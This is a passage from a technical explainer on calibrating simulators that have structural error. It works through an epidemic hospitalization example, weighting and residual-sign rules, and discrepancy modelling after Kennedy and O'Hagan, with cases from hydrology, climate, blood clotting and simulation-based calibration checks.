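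To fit both, the modeller divides each gap between record and simulator by an error scale, which is the typical size of a miss due to noise. Here the scales are 100 hospitalizations and 15 deaths. Weighted least squares chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes the sum of the squared results:

$$\left(\frac{1000-\theta}{100}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{150-0.10\,\theta}{15}\right)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

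$$\hat\theta = \frac{1000/100^2 + 0.10 \times 150/15^2}{1/100^2 + 0.10^2/15^2} \approx 1154.$$

The fitted simulator produces 1,154 hospitalizations, which is an average of 1,000 and 1,500 with about 69 per cent of the weight on 1,000. This is 15 per cent too many hospitalizations, while the 115 deaths it produces are 23 per cent too few.

### Changing the weights

A smaller error scale gives an outcome more weight. The table keeps the scale for hospitalizations at 100 and changes the one for deaths.

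| Error scale for deaths | Fitted $\theta$ | Error in hospitalizations | Error in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,050 | +5% | −30% |
| 15 | 1,154 | +15% | −23% |
| 10 | 1,250 | +25% | −17% |
| 5 | 1,400 | +40% | −7% |

The simulator always produces 10 deaths per 100 hospitalizations, but the recorded ratio is 15 per 100. A fit that matches hospitalizations exactly therefore underpredicts deaths by a third, while one that matches deaths exactly overpredicts hospitalizations by 50 per cent. Changing the weights on the two outcomes shifts the error between them, but no choice of weights removes it from both.

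The amount of data also acts as a weight, because each observation adds a term to the sum. In *Towards robust statistical inference for complex computer models*, Oberpriller, Cameron and colleagues (2021) cut the weight of the more plentiful data to a tenth in a deliberately faulty forest simulator. This reduced the error in the other outcome and slightly increased the error in the down-weighted one, which they considered a large improvement overall. In *Issues in calibrating models with multiple unbalanced constraints*, Cameron, Hartig and colleagues (2022) argue against the practice because it treats a symptom, and they quote a warning from fisheries research that analysts "cannot weigh their way out of a misspecified model".

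Estimating the noise sizes along with the parameters, as in the 2024 CityCOVID fit, makes the weights depend on the fit itself. This changes the answer in the example. Suppose the 1,000 hospitalizations and 150 deaths are averages of many repeated counts, whose standard deviations are 100 and 15. The likelihood is now highest at a $\theta$ of about 1,020, where hospitalizations are 2 per cent too high and deaths 32 per cent too low. The estimated noise in the deaths rises from 15 to about 50, so most of the shortfall in deaths is treated as noise and the calibration follows the hospitalizations almost exclusively.

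### The general rule

The example is a case of a rule that holds for any least-squares fit. In the notation of Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares*, the weighted residual of observation $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{y_i - f_i(\theta)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the observation, $f_i(\theta)$ is the simulator's output and $\sigma_i$ is the error scale. A positive residual means that the simulator is too low. Let $s_i$ be the weighted sensitivity, which is how much $f_i$ rises per unit of $\theta$, divided by $\sigma_i$. The sum of squares has a slope proportional to $-\sum r_i s_i$, and at a minimum inside the allowed range the slope is zero:

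$$\sum_i r_i\, s_i = 0.$$

In the example, the residuals are −1.54 for hospitalizations and +2.31 for deaths, and the sensitivities are 0.0100 and 0.0067. The products are −0.0154 and +0.0154.

If $\theta$ raises every outcome, all the sensitivities are positive, so the sum can be zero only if the fit is perfect or the residuals include both signs. An imperfect fit must therefore overpredict at least one outcome and underpredict at least one other. If $\theta$ raises one of two outcomes and lowers the other, the same equation implies that both errors have the same sign.

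Two lists of numbers are orthogonal when the products of their matching entries add up to zero, which means the arrows they represent are at right angles. As a simulator's parameters vary, its outputs trace out a curve or surface in the space of possible data, and the best fit is the point on it nearest to the observations. At that point, according to *The Geometry of the Non-Linear Least Squares Adjustment* (2011), the error is orthogonal to the surface.

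The rule holds whatever makes the fit imperfect. Even a flawless simulator fitted to two noisy counts would overpredict one and underpredict the other, so opposite signs are evidence of a fault only if the errors are too large to be noise. In the example, the squared residuals add up to 7.7. With noise alone, the sum would average 1 and would be at least 7.7 in about one fit in 180.

Varner (2026), in *ParetoEnsembles.jl*, gives a case where the conflict is mild. He fitted five parameters of a gene-expression simulator to measurements of a protein and of the messenger RNA that carries the instructions for making it. Parameter values that fitted the RNA best tended to fit the protein worse, and vice versa. Even so, the ensemble's 95 per cent interval covered the data at every time point, so this trade-off did not show that the simulator was wrong.

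### Several parameters and many days

The rule gives one equation for each parameter, and each equation sums over all the days and outcomes. A parameter that raises every output on every day still forces residuals of both signs, but they can balance within each series. For example, simulated hospitalizations and deaths could both be too high in March and too low in May. The simulator could also persistently overpredict one series and underpredict the other, but the equations don't require it.

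The rule is even weaker for CityCOVID. Its hospital series is the daily change in occupied beds, which a larger epidemic raises while the wards are filling and lowers while they are emptying, so the sensitivities are positive at some times and negative at others. The biases that Robertson and colleagues found are consistent with the rule but cannot be predicted from it alone.

We can conclude more when a fitted parameter affects only one outcome. Suppose the calibration could also adjust the proportion of patients who die, and that raising it increased predicted deaths on every day without changing the hospital series. The death residuals would then have to balance among themselves, so the simulator could not underpredict deaths on every day. Because CityCOVID's fitted parameters all concerned the spread of the virus, its death residuals did not have to balance in this way.

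If we also fit the proportion who die, the simulator matches the example's two totals exactly, at $\theta = 1000$ and 15 per cent, but those values may still be wrong. Each added parameter gives the calibration another way to compensate for the simulator's error, and the residuals contain only the error that remains. *Goodness-of-fit tests on manifolds* (2019) states this precisely for small errors and large samples. If $\gamma$ is the simulator's error and $P\gamma$ is the part of it that small parameter changes can imitate, the average residual is the remainder, $(I-P)\gamma$.

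The effect can be misleading even with one parameter. Suppose that the true value of $\theta$ is 1,000 and that the simulator's only fault is that it predicts 50 too few deaths. At the correct $\theta$, the residuals in error scales are 0 for hospitalizations and +3.33 for deaths. Calibration raises $\theta$ by 154, which recovers some of the missing deaths and changes the residuals to −1.54 and +2.31. Because of this compensation, the simulator overpredicts hospitalizations, which it would not have done at the correct $\theta$. An error in the hospitalization forecast therefore need not come from the part of the simulator that models hospital admissions.

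### When a parameter reaches the edge of its range

The rule requires the best fit to lie inside the allowed range. Suppose the modeller had capped $\theta$ at 900. The fit would still be improving at that limit, so the calibration would stop there. Predicted hospitalizations would then be 10 per cent too low and deaths 40 per cent too low. If the range had instead started at 1,600, both would be too high.

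A parameter at its limit doesn't always make the errors share a sign. With an upper limit of 1,100, the simulator overpredicts hospitalizations by 10 per cent and underpredicts deaths by 27 per cent, so the errors still have opposite signs. They share a sign only when the limits exclude every value between 1,000 and 1,500. When the errors share a sign and a parameter is at its limit, that is a reason to check whether the range was too narrow before considering other causes.

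A strong prior can act as a softer edge. Transtrum and colleagues treat a prior as an additional residual, which pulls the parameter towards the value the modeller expected. If the prior for $\theta$ is centred on 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the best fit falls to 968, and the simulator underpredicts both outcomes.

Edges are common in simulators with many parameters. Transtrum and colleagues found that fitting algorithms tend to push parameters towards extreme values, where changing them no longer affects the outputs.

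### Three explanations for the same errors

Opposite errors that are too large to be noise show that the two data series cannot be fitted together within the allowed settings. They do not show why. The records of 1,000 hospitalizations and 150 deaths could have arisen in several ways:

- The fixed parameter is wrong, and 15 per cent of hospital patients die.
- The equations are incomplete. Ten per cent of patients die, but another 50 people die without reaching a hospital.
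- The hospital data are wrong. There were 1,500 hospitalizations, the records missed a third of them, and the simulator's 10 per cent is correct.

The calibration receives the same two numbers in each case, so it returns the same $\theta$ and the same residuals. Even the direction of the hospital error is uncertain. If the records missed 500 patients, the forecast of 1,154 is above the recorded number but below the true number.

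Cameron and colleagues demonstrated the same ambiguity with a small simulator of carbon in vegetation, roots and soil. They used it to generate artificial data, so they knew the right answers. In one experiment they removed the roots from the simulator before fitting it. In another they left the simulator intact but multiplied the soil data by 0.8. Both times they fitted the simulator to 2,048 daily soil measurements and only six vegetation measurements, and it matched the soil data but diverged from the vegetation data. When the Simulator was intact and the data were sound, it did not diverge from the vegetation data, even with only six measurements.

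When the fit used as many vegetation measurements as soil measurements, the misfit almost disappeared in both experiments. The faults remained, but wrong parameter values now hid them. In the simulator without roots, for example, the fitted vegetation turnover rate more than doubled. A good fit to several outcomes therefore does not guarantee that the simulator and the data are sound.

### Trade-offs in simulators of rivers and land

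Hydrologists often meet this problem because they fit simulators to both streamflow and evapotranspiration, the water that returns to the air from soil, open water and plants. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate calibration can increase simulated discharge uncertainty and model equifinality*, ran a seven-parameter simulator at 100,000 settings for each of 12 Australian river catchments. No setting ranked among the best 100 for both streamflow and evapotranspiration in any catchment. When they chose the best 100 on a combined score, many of those settings were in neither of the two single-outcome top 100s, and the range of simulated streamflow widened in 11 of the 12 catchments.

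Requiring a place in the best 100 is strict, and Pool and colleagues acknowledge that a looser standard might produce some overlap. They think the simulator's structure is the most likely cause of the lack of overlap, partly because satellite estimates and ground measurements of evapotranspiration led to the same result. Their score for evapotranspiration doesn't measure whether the total is too high or too low, so the study shows that the outcomes conflict but can't show whether their biases are opposite.

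Ray, Swiler and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating a model discrepancy term for the Community Land Model*, fitted three parameters to runoff and to latent heat, the energy that evaporation carries away. The simulator could match either one, but the two fits needed quite different parameter values. When they fitted both together, their estimate of the structural error was six times larger. That estimate was the fitted size of the noise, which does not separate errors in the simulator from errors in the data. The two kinds of data also came from different sites, so differences between the sites may explain some of the conflict.

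A study of the Ganges gives both the sizes and the directions of the errors. Hasan, Döll and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits and trade-offs of multi-variable calibration*, fitted ten parameters of WaterGAP, a global water simulator, to streamflow, evapotranspiration, total water storage and surface water storage. They tried all 15 combinations of the four data types. The table shows the average scores from four of those combinations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than forecasting the observed average every month.

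| Data used in the fit | Streamflow | Evapotranspiration | Total storage | Surface storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streamflow | 0.97 | 0.54 | −4.07 | 0.56 |
| Evapotranspiration | −14.83 | 0.96 | −2.56 | −4.39 |
| Streamflow and evapotranspiration | 0.96 | 0.93 | −5.93 | −0.09 |
| All four | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Streamflow and evapotranspiration can be fitted together almost as well as separately, but only with settings that get total storage badly wrong. Fitting all four data types corrects the storage error but makes the fit to streamflow and evapotranspiration somewhat worse. In the overall compromise setting, average streamflow was too high in every calendar month, by 26.8 per cent of the observed mean. Average evapotranspiration was too low in every month except March, and its average deviation was 10.2 per cent.

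The standard version of WaterGAP, which is calibrated to streamflow alone, had deviations of 7.5 per cent for streamflow and 39.5 per cent for evapotranspiration. This resembles the effect of changing the weights, but the two are not directly comparable because the standard calibration adjusts a different set of parameters. Annual evapotranspiration in the standard version was off by only 5.1 per cent, so most of the 39.5 per cent came from monthly errors that cancelled out over the year.

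One of the ten fitted parameters multiplies the rainfall. More rain raises both streamflow and evapotranspiration, so changing this parameter could not correct an excess of one and a shortage of the other at the same time. A parameter that shifts water from streamflow to evapotranspiration could correct both, but the scores suggest that fitting the storage data prevents this shift.

Errors in the data may also contribute. The records that Hasan and colleagues used give the Ganges basin 1,119 mm of rain and snow a year, 402 mm of streamflow, 621 mm of evapotranspiration and a 14 mm fall in storage, which leaves about 109 mm unaccounted for. WaterGAP's water budget always balances, so with the recorded rainfall it cannot match all of these averages at once. Reducing the rainfall by a tenth would close the gap, but Hasan and colleagues cite evidence that rainfall datasets for India are already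 too low.

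## What makes an error structural

Modellers call an error structural when better parameter values would not remove it. Published definitions differ on what makes parameter values better and which parameters the modeller may change, so the same fault can be structural under one definition but not another. The "model-form error" diagnosed in CityCOVID, for example, could be a wrong rule or just a wrong number in the simulator.

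### Three definitions

The most common definition of structural error is the discrepancy $d$, the gap between reality and the simulator's output at its best parameter values, $x^*$. *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model* (McNeall, Williams and colleagues, 2016) describes the best values as those at which the simulator's output gives as much information as it can about the real system. It refers readers to Goldstein and Rougier's *Reified Bayesian Modelling and Inference for Physical Systems* (2009). Modellers who use this definition usually assume that $d$ is independent of $x^*$, according to the documentation of mogp-emulator, a software package for building surrogates.

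That assumption becomes awkward once a modeller considers improving the simulator, because an improved version would have its own best values and its own discrepancy. Goldstein and Rougier therefore relate the existing simulator to possible improved versions, and those versions to reality.

Williamson and colleagues proposed a more practical test, which McNeall and colleagues quote. A bias is structural if changing the parameters cannot remove it "without introducing more serious biases to the model". It doesn't require knowing the best parameter values, but the modeller has to decide which biases are more serious. In the earlier example with 1,000 hospitalizations and 150 deaths, raising $\theta$ to 1,500 removes the shortfall in deaths but creates a 50 per cent excess of hospitalizations. The shortfall is structural if the modeller considers that excess more serious.

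Statisticians more often speak of misspecification, which means that no parameter value makes the model reproduce the true distribution of the data. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model has no true parameter value, so calibration can only aim for the value that brings the model's distribution closest to the real one. This definition covers the scatter of the data as well as their average, so a simulator with no bias is still misspecified if its noise has the wrong size.

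### A perfect fit with a wrong parameter

A simulator can also be well specified and still return a wrong parameter. In an example from Ruhlmann and colleagues, observations scatter around a physical quantity $\theta^*$. The simulator has the right scatter but adds a constant $\lambda$:

$$\text{reality: } y \sim N(\theta^*, \sigma^2), \qquad \text{simulator: } x \sim N(\theta + \lambda, \sigma^2).$$

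At $\theta = \theta^* - \lambda$ the two distributions are identical, so the simulator is not misspecified. If the prior is normal with mean $\theta_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the posterior mean after $N$ observations is

$$\mu_N = \frac{\theta_0/\sigma_0^2 + \sum_i (y_i - \lambda)/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2}.$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $\theta^* - \lambda$, and the prior stops mattering.

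Suppose a hospital admits an average of 20 local influenza patients a day, and the simulator wrongly adds 3 patients a day from other towns. Calibration compensates by lowering the simulated number of local patients to 17. The simulated admissions then match the records, with no bias and a flat rank histogram, and more records of the same kind won't reveal the error. The error affects forecasts when conditions change. If a vaccine halves local infections, real admissions fall to 10 a day, but the simulator forecasts $17/2 + 3 = 11.5$.

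Under Williamson's test, there is no structural error here before the vaccine arrives, because there is no bias to remove. Under the best-values definition, the discrepancy is zero if "best" means the best-fitting value, 17, but −3 patients a day if it means the physically true value, 20. Both readings appear in the literature on the same statistical model. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, interpret its parameter as the best-fitting value, whereas Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, call it the true value "from a physical point of view".

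*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) separates physical parameters, whose true values are of interest in themselves, from tuning parameters, which modellers adjust only to make the simulator fit better. The proportion of hospital patients who die is a physical parameter, so a calibration that estimates it wrongly has failed in one of its purposes even if the forecasts are good.

### Wrong numbers, missing processes and wrong equations

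Before the vaccine, the extra 3 patients a day caused no visible bias because the calibration could adjust the number of local patients. Whether a fault remains visible after fitting always depends on which parameters the calibration can adjust. In the hospital example, where the simulator assumes that 10 per cent of patients die, three different faults could each explain the records of 1,000 hospitalizations and 150 deaths:

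- A wrong fixed parameter. In reality 15 per cent of patients die.
- A missing process. Ten per cent of patients die, and another 50 people die in a care home without reaching hospital.
- A wrong equation. The chance of dying rises in proportion to the number of patients, because crowded wards give worse care. It is 15 per cent with 1,000 patients and 7.5 per cent with 500.

In all three cases, the calibration can match both records only if it also adjusts the proportion who die to 15 per cent. If a second wave then sends 500 people to hospital but does not reach the care home, the refitted simulator forecasts 75 deaths.

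| Fault | Fitting $\theta$ only | Fitting $\theta$ and the proportion who die | Real deaths in the second wave | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixed parameter | Records conflict | Perfect fit, right values | 75 | 75 |
| Missing process | Records conflict | Perfect fit, wrong proportion | 50 | 75 |
| Wrong equation | Records conflict | Perfect fit, proportion right for the first wave only | 38 | 75 |

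Estimating the proportion who die, instead of fixing it, corrects the error caused by a wrong fixed value. It only hides the effects of the missing process and the wrong equation, which reappear as soon as conditions change. It therefore makes sense to reserve "structural error" for faulty rules and omissions in the simulator, and to name wrong fixed parameters separately. Many authors use the term more broadly. Varner, for instance, calls a test with wrong fixed rate constants a test of "structural error". Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, splits the total error into structural, parameter and numerical parts, where the numerical part comes from solving the equations approximately. Smyl adds that the split is not unique and that data can identify only some combinations of the parts.

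Whether an error is structural or lies in a parameter value can depend on how the model is written. Suppose doctors learned to treat the disease during the epidemic, so that 20 per cent of patients died in March and 10 per cent in May. A model with a constant fatality rate has a structural error, because no single value is right for both months. If the modeller gives each month its own rate, the problem becomes one of choosing parameter values.

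### The hospital death probability in CityCOVID

If the hospital death probability in CityCOVID was too low, none of the three calibrations could have corrected it, because they all kept it fixed. The resulting misfit would look the same as one caused by a wrong equation.

The low hospital death rate that Robertson and colleagues diagnosed could come from a wrong number in a correct rule, or from a wrong rule, such as one that ignores a change in treatment during the spring. Alternatively, the death rate in simulated hospitals could be right, and the model could be missing a process that causes deaths at home or in nursing homes. The Chicago death series included deaths outside hospital, so the data do not rule this out.

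If the fault is only a wrong number, Williamson's test can give opposite results for the same simulator, depending on which parameters are adjusted. It may be impossible to remove the bias by adjusting the four parameters that Robertson and colleagues fitted, even if adding a fifth would make it easy. A claim that CityCOVID has a structural error is therefore incomplete unless it lists the parameters tried.

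### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

Instead of deciding in advance whether an error lies in the parameters or elsewhere, a modeller can try to estimate both at once. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this and illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. In its basic form, their model for observation $i$ is

$$y_i = f(u_i, \theta) + \delta(u_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $u_i$ is a known condition, such as the day of the epidemic, and $\delta$ is a discrepancy that varies with the condition. (They also allow an unknown constant to multiply the simulator's output.)

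Because $\delta$ is an unknown function, it needs a prior over functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process with mean zero. Before seeing the data, the modeller considers positive and negative discrepancies equally likely, expects a typical size $\tau$, and expects similar discrepancies under similar conditions. Tuo and Wu write out the resulting posterior. Apart from the priors on the other quantities and terms that depend only on the size and smoothness settings, its logarithm is

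$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(u_i,\theta) - \delta_i\big)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} C^{-1} \boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ lists the discrepancies at the observed conditions and $C$ contains their prior correlations. The sum penalizes a poor fit. The other term penalizes discrepancies that are large or that change abruptly between similar conditions.

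For any $\theta$, the discrepancy $\delta(u) = \zeta(u) - f(u,\theta)$ makes the fit perfect, where $\zeta(u)$ is the true behaviour of the real system. O'Hagan points out that even unlimited data would only determine $\zeta$ exactly within the range of the observations, and $\theta$ could in principle still be anything. Statisticians call such a parameter non-identifiable.

In the hospital example, matching both records requires discrepancies of 0 hospitalizations and +50 deaths if $\theta = 1000$, −154 and +35 if $\theta = 1154$, and −500 and 0 if $\theta = 1500$. If the modeller's prior centres both discrepancies on zero, with standard deviations of 100 hospitalizations and 15 deaths, the most probable value of $\theta$ is 1154. Least squares gave the same value without a discrepancy term, because it minimizes the same weighted squares that the prior penalizes.

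Adding the term still helps because it widens the posterior around a value that may be wrong. If measurement noise has those standard deviations too, the uncertainty in $\theta$ rises from 83 people to 118. Forecasts are also less affected than parameter estimates. Tuo and Wu proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the model's predictions converge to the real system's behaviour as observations fill the range of conditions, even though its parameter estimates can be unreasonable.

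### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied these effects in a simulator with one parameter. A machine turns effort $u$ into work. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort, while the real machine loses some work to friction:

$$f(u,\theta) = \theta u, \qquad \zeta(u) = \frac{0.65\,u}{1 + 0.05\,u}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ is the machine's efficiency without friction, and its true value is 0.65. O'Hagan's slides give the results of fitting the simulator with no discrepancy term. The table shows the estimate of $\theta$, with its standard deviation in brackets, for observations spread evenly over three ranges of effort.

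| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data narrow the calibration's uncertainty around a wrong value. For efforts of 2 to 6, the true value is 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and 17 with 91. The estimate of 0.656 in the first column is close to the true value only by chance, since unlimited data from the same range would give 0.605. The estimates differ between ranges of effort because friction takes a larger share of the work at high effort.

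With $\theta = 0.565$, the fitted simulator underpredicts the work for efforts below about 3 and overpredicts it above. Its prediction is 9 per cent too low at an effort of 1, 4 per cent too high at 4, and 13 per cent too high at 6, which is beyond the data. Correcting only the parameter, to its true value of 0.65, would make the forecast at 6 worse, at 30 per cent too high. The fitted value is wrong partly because it compensates for the missing friction.

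O'Hagan's other example is an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator wrongly assumes exponential cooling. With 91 observations from each of three periods, each later and longer than the last, the estimated initial heating rate was 10.6, 11.1 and 12.8. The true rate is 10, and the standard deviations were all below 0.2. Because the real cooling is not exponential, nothing in reality corresponds directly to the simulator's cooling parameter, so O'Hagan had to define its true value from the slope of the real curve at one point.

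Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a mean-zero Gaussian process discrepancy to the model of the machine. The posterior for $\theta$ became much broader and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5 were good and improved with more observations. More data did not improve predictions at an effort of 6, because all the observations lay between 0 and 4.

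### Adding knowledge about the discrepancy

Since the data cannot separate $\theta$ from $\delta$, the modeller must supply information about the discrepancy. For the machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used the fact that friction causes no loss at zero effort and greater losses as effort rises. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With this realistic prior, the calibration recovered the true parameter value.

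*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that modellers rarely have such precise information about slopes. Its method needs only the total discrepancy over some range of conditions, and its results for the machine show how much the efficiency estimate depends on that total. If the modeller assumes that the discrepancy averages zero over efforts from 0.2 to 4, the estimate is 0.574. If the modeller assumes this only for efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction is slight, the estimate is 0.628. To get exactly 0.65, the modeller has to specify that the discrepancy integrates to −0.6035 over the whole range, which amounts to already knowing the friction losses.

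Li and Xiong extend this method. They call the discrepancy at the true parameter value intrinsic and the additional discrepancy at any other value parametric. They represent the parametric part more flexibly than before, and report that their method forecasts the thermal stability of mirrors much better than existing methods at temperatures far above those in the data. The modeller still has to specify the average intrinsic discrepancy, which is zero by default.

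Plumlee's solution from 2017 does not require knowledge of the particular system. As Li and Xiong explain, it allows only discrepancies that are orthogonal to the simulator's sensitivity to its parameters. In other words, $\delta$ may not contain anything that a small change in $\theta$ could imitate. This makes the parameter identifiable, but the value it identifies is the best fit. For the machine, the sensitivity to $\theta$ is simply $u$, so the condition is

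$$\int u\,\delta(u)\,du = 0.$$

Over efforts from 0.2 to 4, only $\theta = 0.5658$ satisfies the orthogonality condition. The real discrepancy at $\theta = 0.65$ can't satisfy it, because friction always reduces the work and so makes the discrepancy negative at every effort. Orthogonality is therefore a reasonable choice for a tuning parameter but a poor one for a physical parameter such as a death probability.

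### Fitting several outputs at once

Another response is to compare the simulator with several kinds of data, since one set of parameter values has to fit them all. McNeall and colleagues compared FAMOUS, a fast, low-resolution climate simulator, with observed forest cover in four regions. When they chose parameters to match the Amazon, the simulator produced far too much forest in Central Africa, South East Asia and North America. When they chose parameters to match those three regions, it produced too little in the Amazon. They concluded that FAMOUS has a structural error.

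Using several outputs does not remove the non-identifiability, because each output has its own unknown discrepancy. The forests conflict only if the modeller rules out a large discrepancy in one of them. The conflict also does not identify the type of fault. McNeall and colleagues suggest that the part of FAMOUS that simulates vegetation may lack some processes, or that the simulated Amazon climate may be wrong. An earlier version of FAMOUS was too dry there. If the climate is wrong, the vegetation rules could be correct but receive the wrong rainfall from the rest of the simulator. The error would then be structural for FAMOUS as a whole but an input error for its vegetation component.

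### Internal and external discrepancy

Experiments on the simulator itself can supply some of the missing knowledge. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) separates internal discrepancy, which modellers can assess through such experiments, from external discrepancy, which they cannot. The paper's examples of internal experiments include varying parameters that are usually kept fixed, letting a constant change over time, adding random noise at each step and solving the equations more accurately.

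The modeller fixes the fitted parameters at one setting and runs the simulator under a range of perturbations that reflect the modeller's uncertainty. The average change estimates the bias that the simplification causes, and the variance across runs measures the uncertainty that the simplification adds. The modeller then repeats this at other settings and, if the results differ between settings, trains a surrogate on them.

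In the hospital example, suppose the modeller thinks that 8 to 16 per cent of patients might die. At $\theta = 1000$, runs with 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 per cent give 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 deaths. Their average is 120, which is 20 above the standard run, and their standard deviation is 32. The 150 recorded deaths are now within one standard deviation of the average, so the records no longer conflict with $\theta = 1000$. The modeller has learned this without new data or an extra calibration parameter.

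This suits a hospital death probability well, since changing a number in the code is usually easy. It would not reveal care home deaths that the simulator omits. Those belong to the external discrepancy, which has to be estimated from judgement or other evidence. Goldstein and colleagues also count as external anything that the modellers could have tested but lacked the time or computing power for. Any error from an untested death probability in a computationally demanding simulator would therefore be external until someone ran the experiment.

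### Wrong rate constants in a blood-clotting simulator

An experiment in Varner's 2026 work on parameter ensembles measures how well fitted parameters can compensate for errors in fixed ones. The simulator tracks 34 substances involved in blood clotting and has 42 rate constants, ten of which Varner calibrated. He first changed six of the other constants by 30 per cent, up or down, and generated artificial data on thrombin, an enzyme central to clotting, at three concentrations of the protein that triggers the process. He then restored the six constants to their original values and fitted the simulator to the data, so that no setting of the ten calibrated constants could reproduce the data perfectly.

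The fitted ensemble still followed the data closely. At three concentrations left out of the fit, it predicted peak thrombin to within 4 to 6 per cent, no worse than the 6 to 7 per cent error when all the fixed constants were right. A modeller who checked only the fit and the predicted peaks would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

The ensemble's spread was much less reliable. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true thrombin curve at only 31 to 48 per cent of time points. With correct fixed constants, coverage had averaged 87 to 90 per cent over five repetitions. The intervals reflect only the variation among the ten fitted constants and omit the uncertainty about the six wrong ones. Varner could measure coverage because he had generated the true curves himself.

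Even when the simulator's fixed constants were correct, one fitted constant was wrong by a factor of five, because changes in other fitted constants compensated for its effect on the thrombin curve. Using wrong fixed constants mainly changed which outcomes were biased. The predicted delay before clotting starts became 5 to 9 per cent too long, whereas the intervals had covered the true delay when the simulator was correct. The predicted total amount of thrombin, previously 4 to 7 per cent too high, came within 2.5 per cent of the true value.

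## Checking the calibration, the inputs and the data

Varner had changed the rate constants himself, so he knew why his clotting forecasts were wrong. A modeller with real data has to rule out faults in the fitting, the inputs and the records before attributing the errors to the simulator. Any of these faults can make a sound simulator overpredict one outcome and underpredict another.

### Faults in the fitting

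A Markov chain that stops too soon or never leaves one of several peaks has not converged, and its draws represent only part of the posterior. The usual test is to start several chains at different settings and see whether they agree. Robertson and colleagues used a stopping check that estimates how many steps each parameter needs, but a chain stuck at one peak can pass such a check. The 2025 calibration of CityCOVID found separate peaks for the time of the first infections, so starting chains at each peak would be a sensible precaution.

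A prior range that excludes the right value often leaves the posterior concentrated at one end of the range. Widening the range and refitting tests for this. Robertson and colleagues chose their four ranges by comparing the output of the earlier IMABC calibration with the data, so a mistake in that calibration could have carried over. They let protective behaviour vary only between 0.407 and 0.492. The posterior for protective behaviour was nearly flat, so the data provided little basis for preferring one value in that range over another, and the posterior provides no information about values outside it.

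The likelihood can also weight the data badly. If the errors move from one outcome to another when the weights change, the modeller should fit each outcome separately to see what the simulator can match. The form of the data also matters. Robertson and colleagues fitted daily changes. If a setting predicts one death a day too few and the noise size is 5, its log-likelihood over 95 days is lower by $95 \times 1^2/(2 \times 5^2) = 1.9$, which makes it about seven times less probable than a setting without the shortfall. The posterior can therefore still include such settings, even though their running total is 95 deaths too low by the last day.

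Their likelihood also treats 95 overlapping weekly averages as independent observations. If the daily errors are independent, this counts the same information about seven times for any parameter whose effect changes slowly. The posterior's standard deviation is then too small by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.6, and a 95 per cent interval contains the true value only about 54 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why the MCMC posteriors were narrower than those from IMABC. Double counting narrows the ensemble without pushing forecasts in a particular direction. With a narrower ensemble, even a small bias puts many observations in the end ranks of a rank histogram.

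However, fitting alone can cause a bias in a consistent direction. In *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models*, Najafzadehkhoei, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 artificial epidemics and fitted the same simulator to them, so the simulator was correct by construction. One method, a form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), still overpredicted infections substantially over the 60 days (a negative bias, because they define bias as true minus predicted infections). A neural network trained to estimate the parameters from the epidemic curve had almost no bias on the same epidemics.

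### Simulation-based calibration

Artificial data are useful because the modeller knows the parameter values behind them. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), turns this into a systematic test of the fitting. For the influenza town, it would go as follows:

1. Draw a value of $\beta$ from the prior. Suppose it is 0.31.
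2. Run the simulator with that value, add recording noise, and keep the 40 days of admissions as if they were real data.
3. Fit the simulator to those admissions and take 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below 0.31. This number, from 0 to 99, is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat everything, say, 1,000 times with new draws from the prior, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

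In symbols, with true value $\tilde\theta$ and posterior draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$, the rank is

$$r = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{\theta_l < \tilde\theta\}.$$

If the fitting is correct, the true value $\tilde\theta$ is equally likely to take any of the $L+1$ ranks. The modeller drew $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and then $\tilde y$ from the simulator, so among all pairs with the same $\tilde y$, the true values follow the posterior $p(\theta \mid \tilde y)$. A correct fit draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$ from that same distribution, so the true value is effectively one more draw. Rank histograms of forecasts rely on the same argument, with the observation in place of the true parameter.

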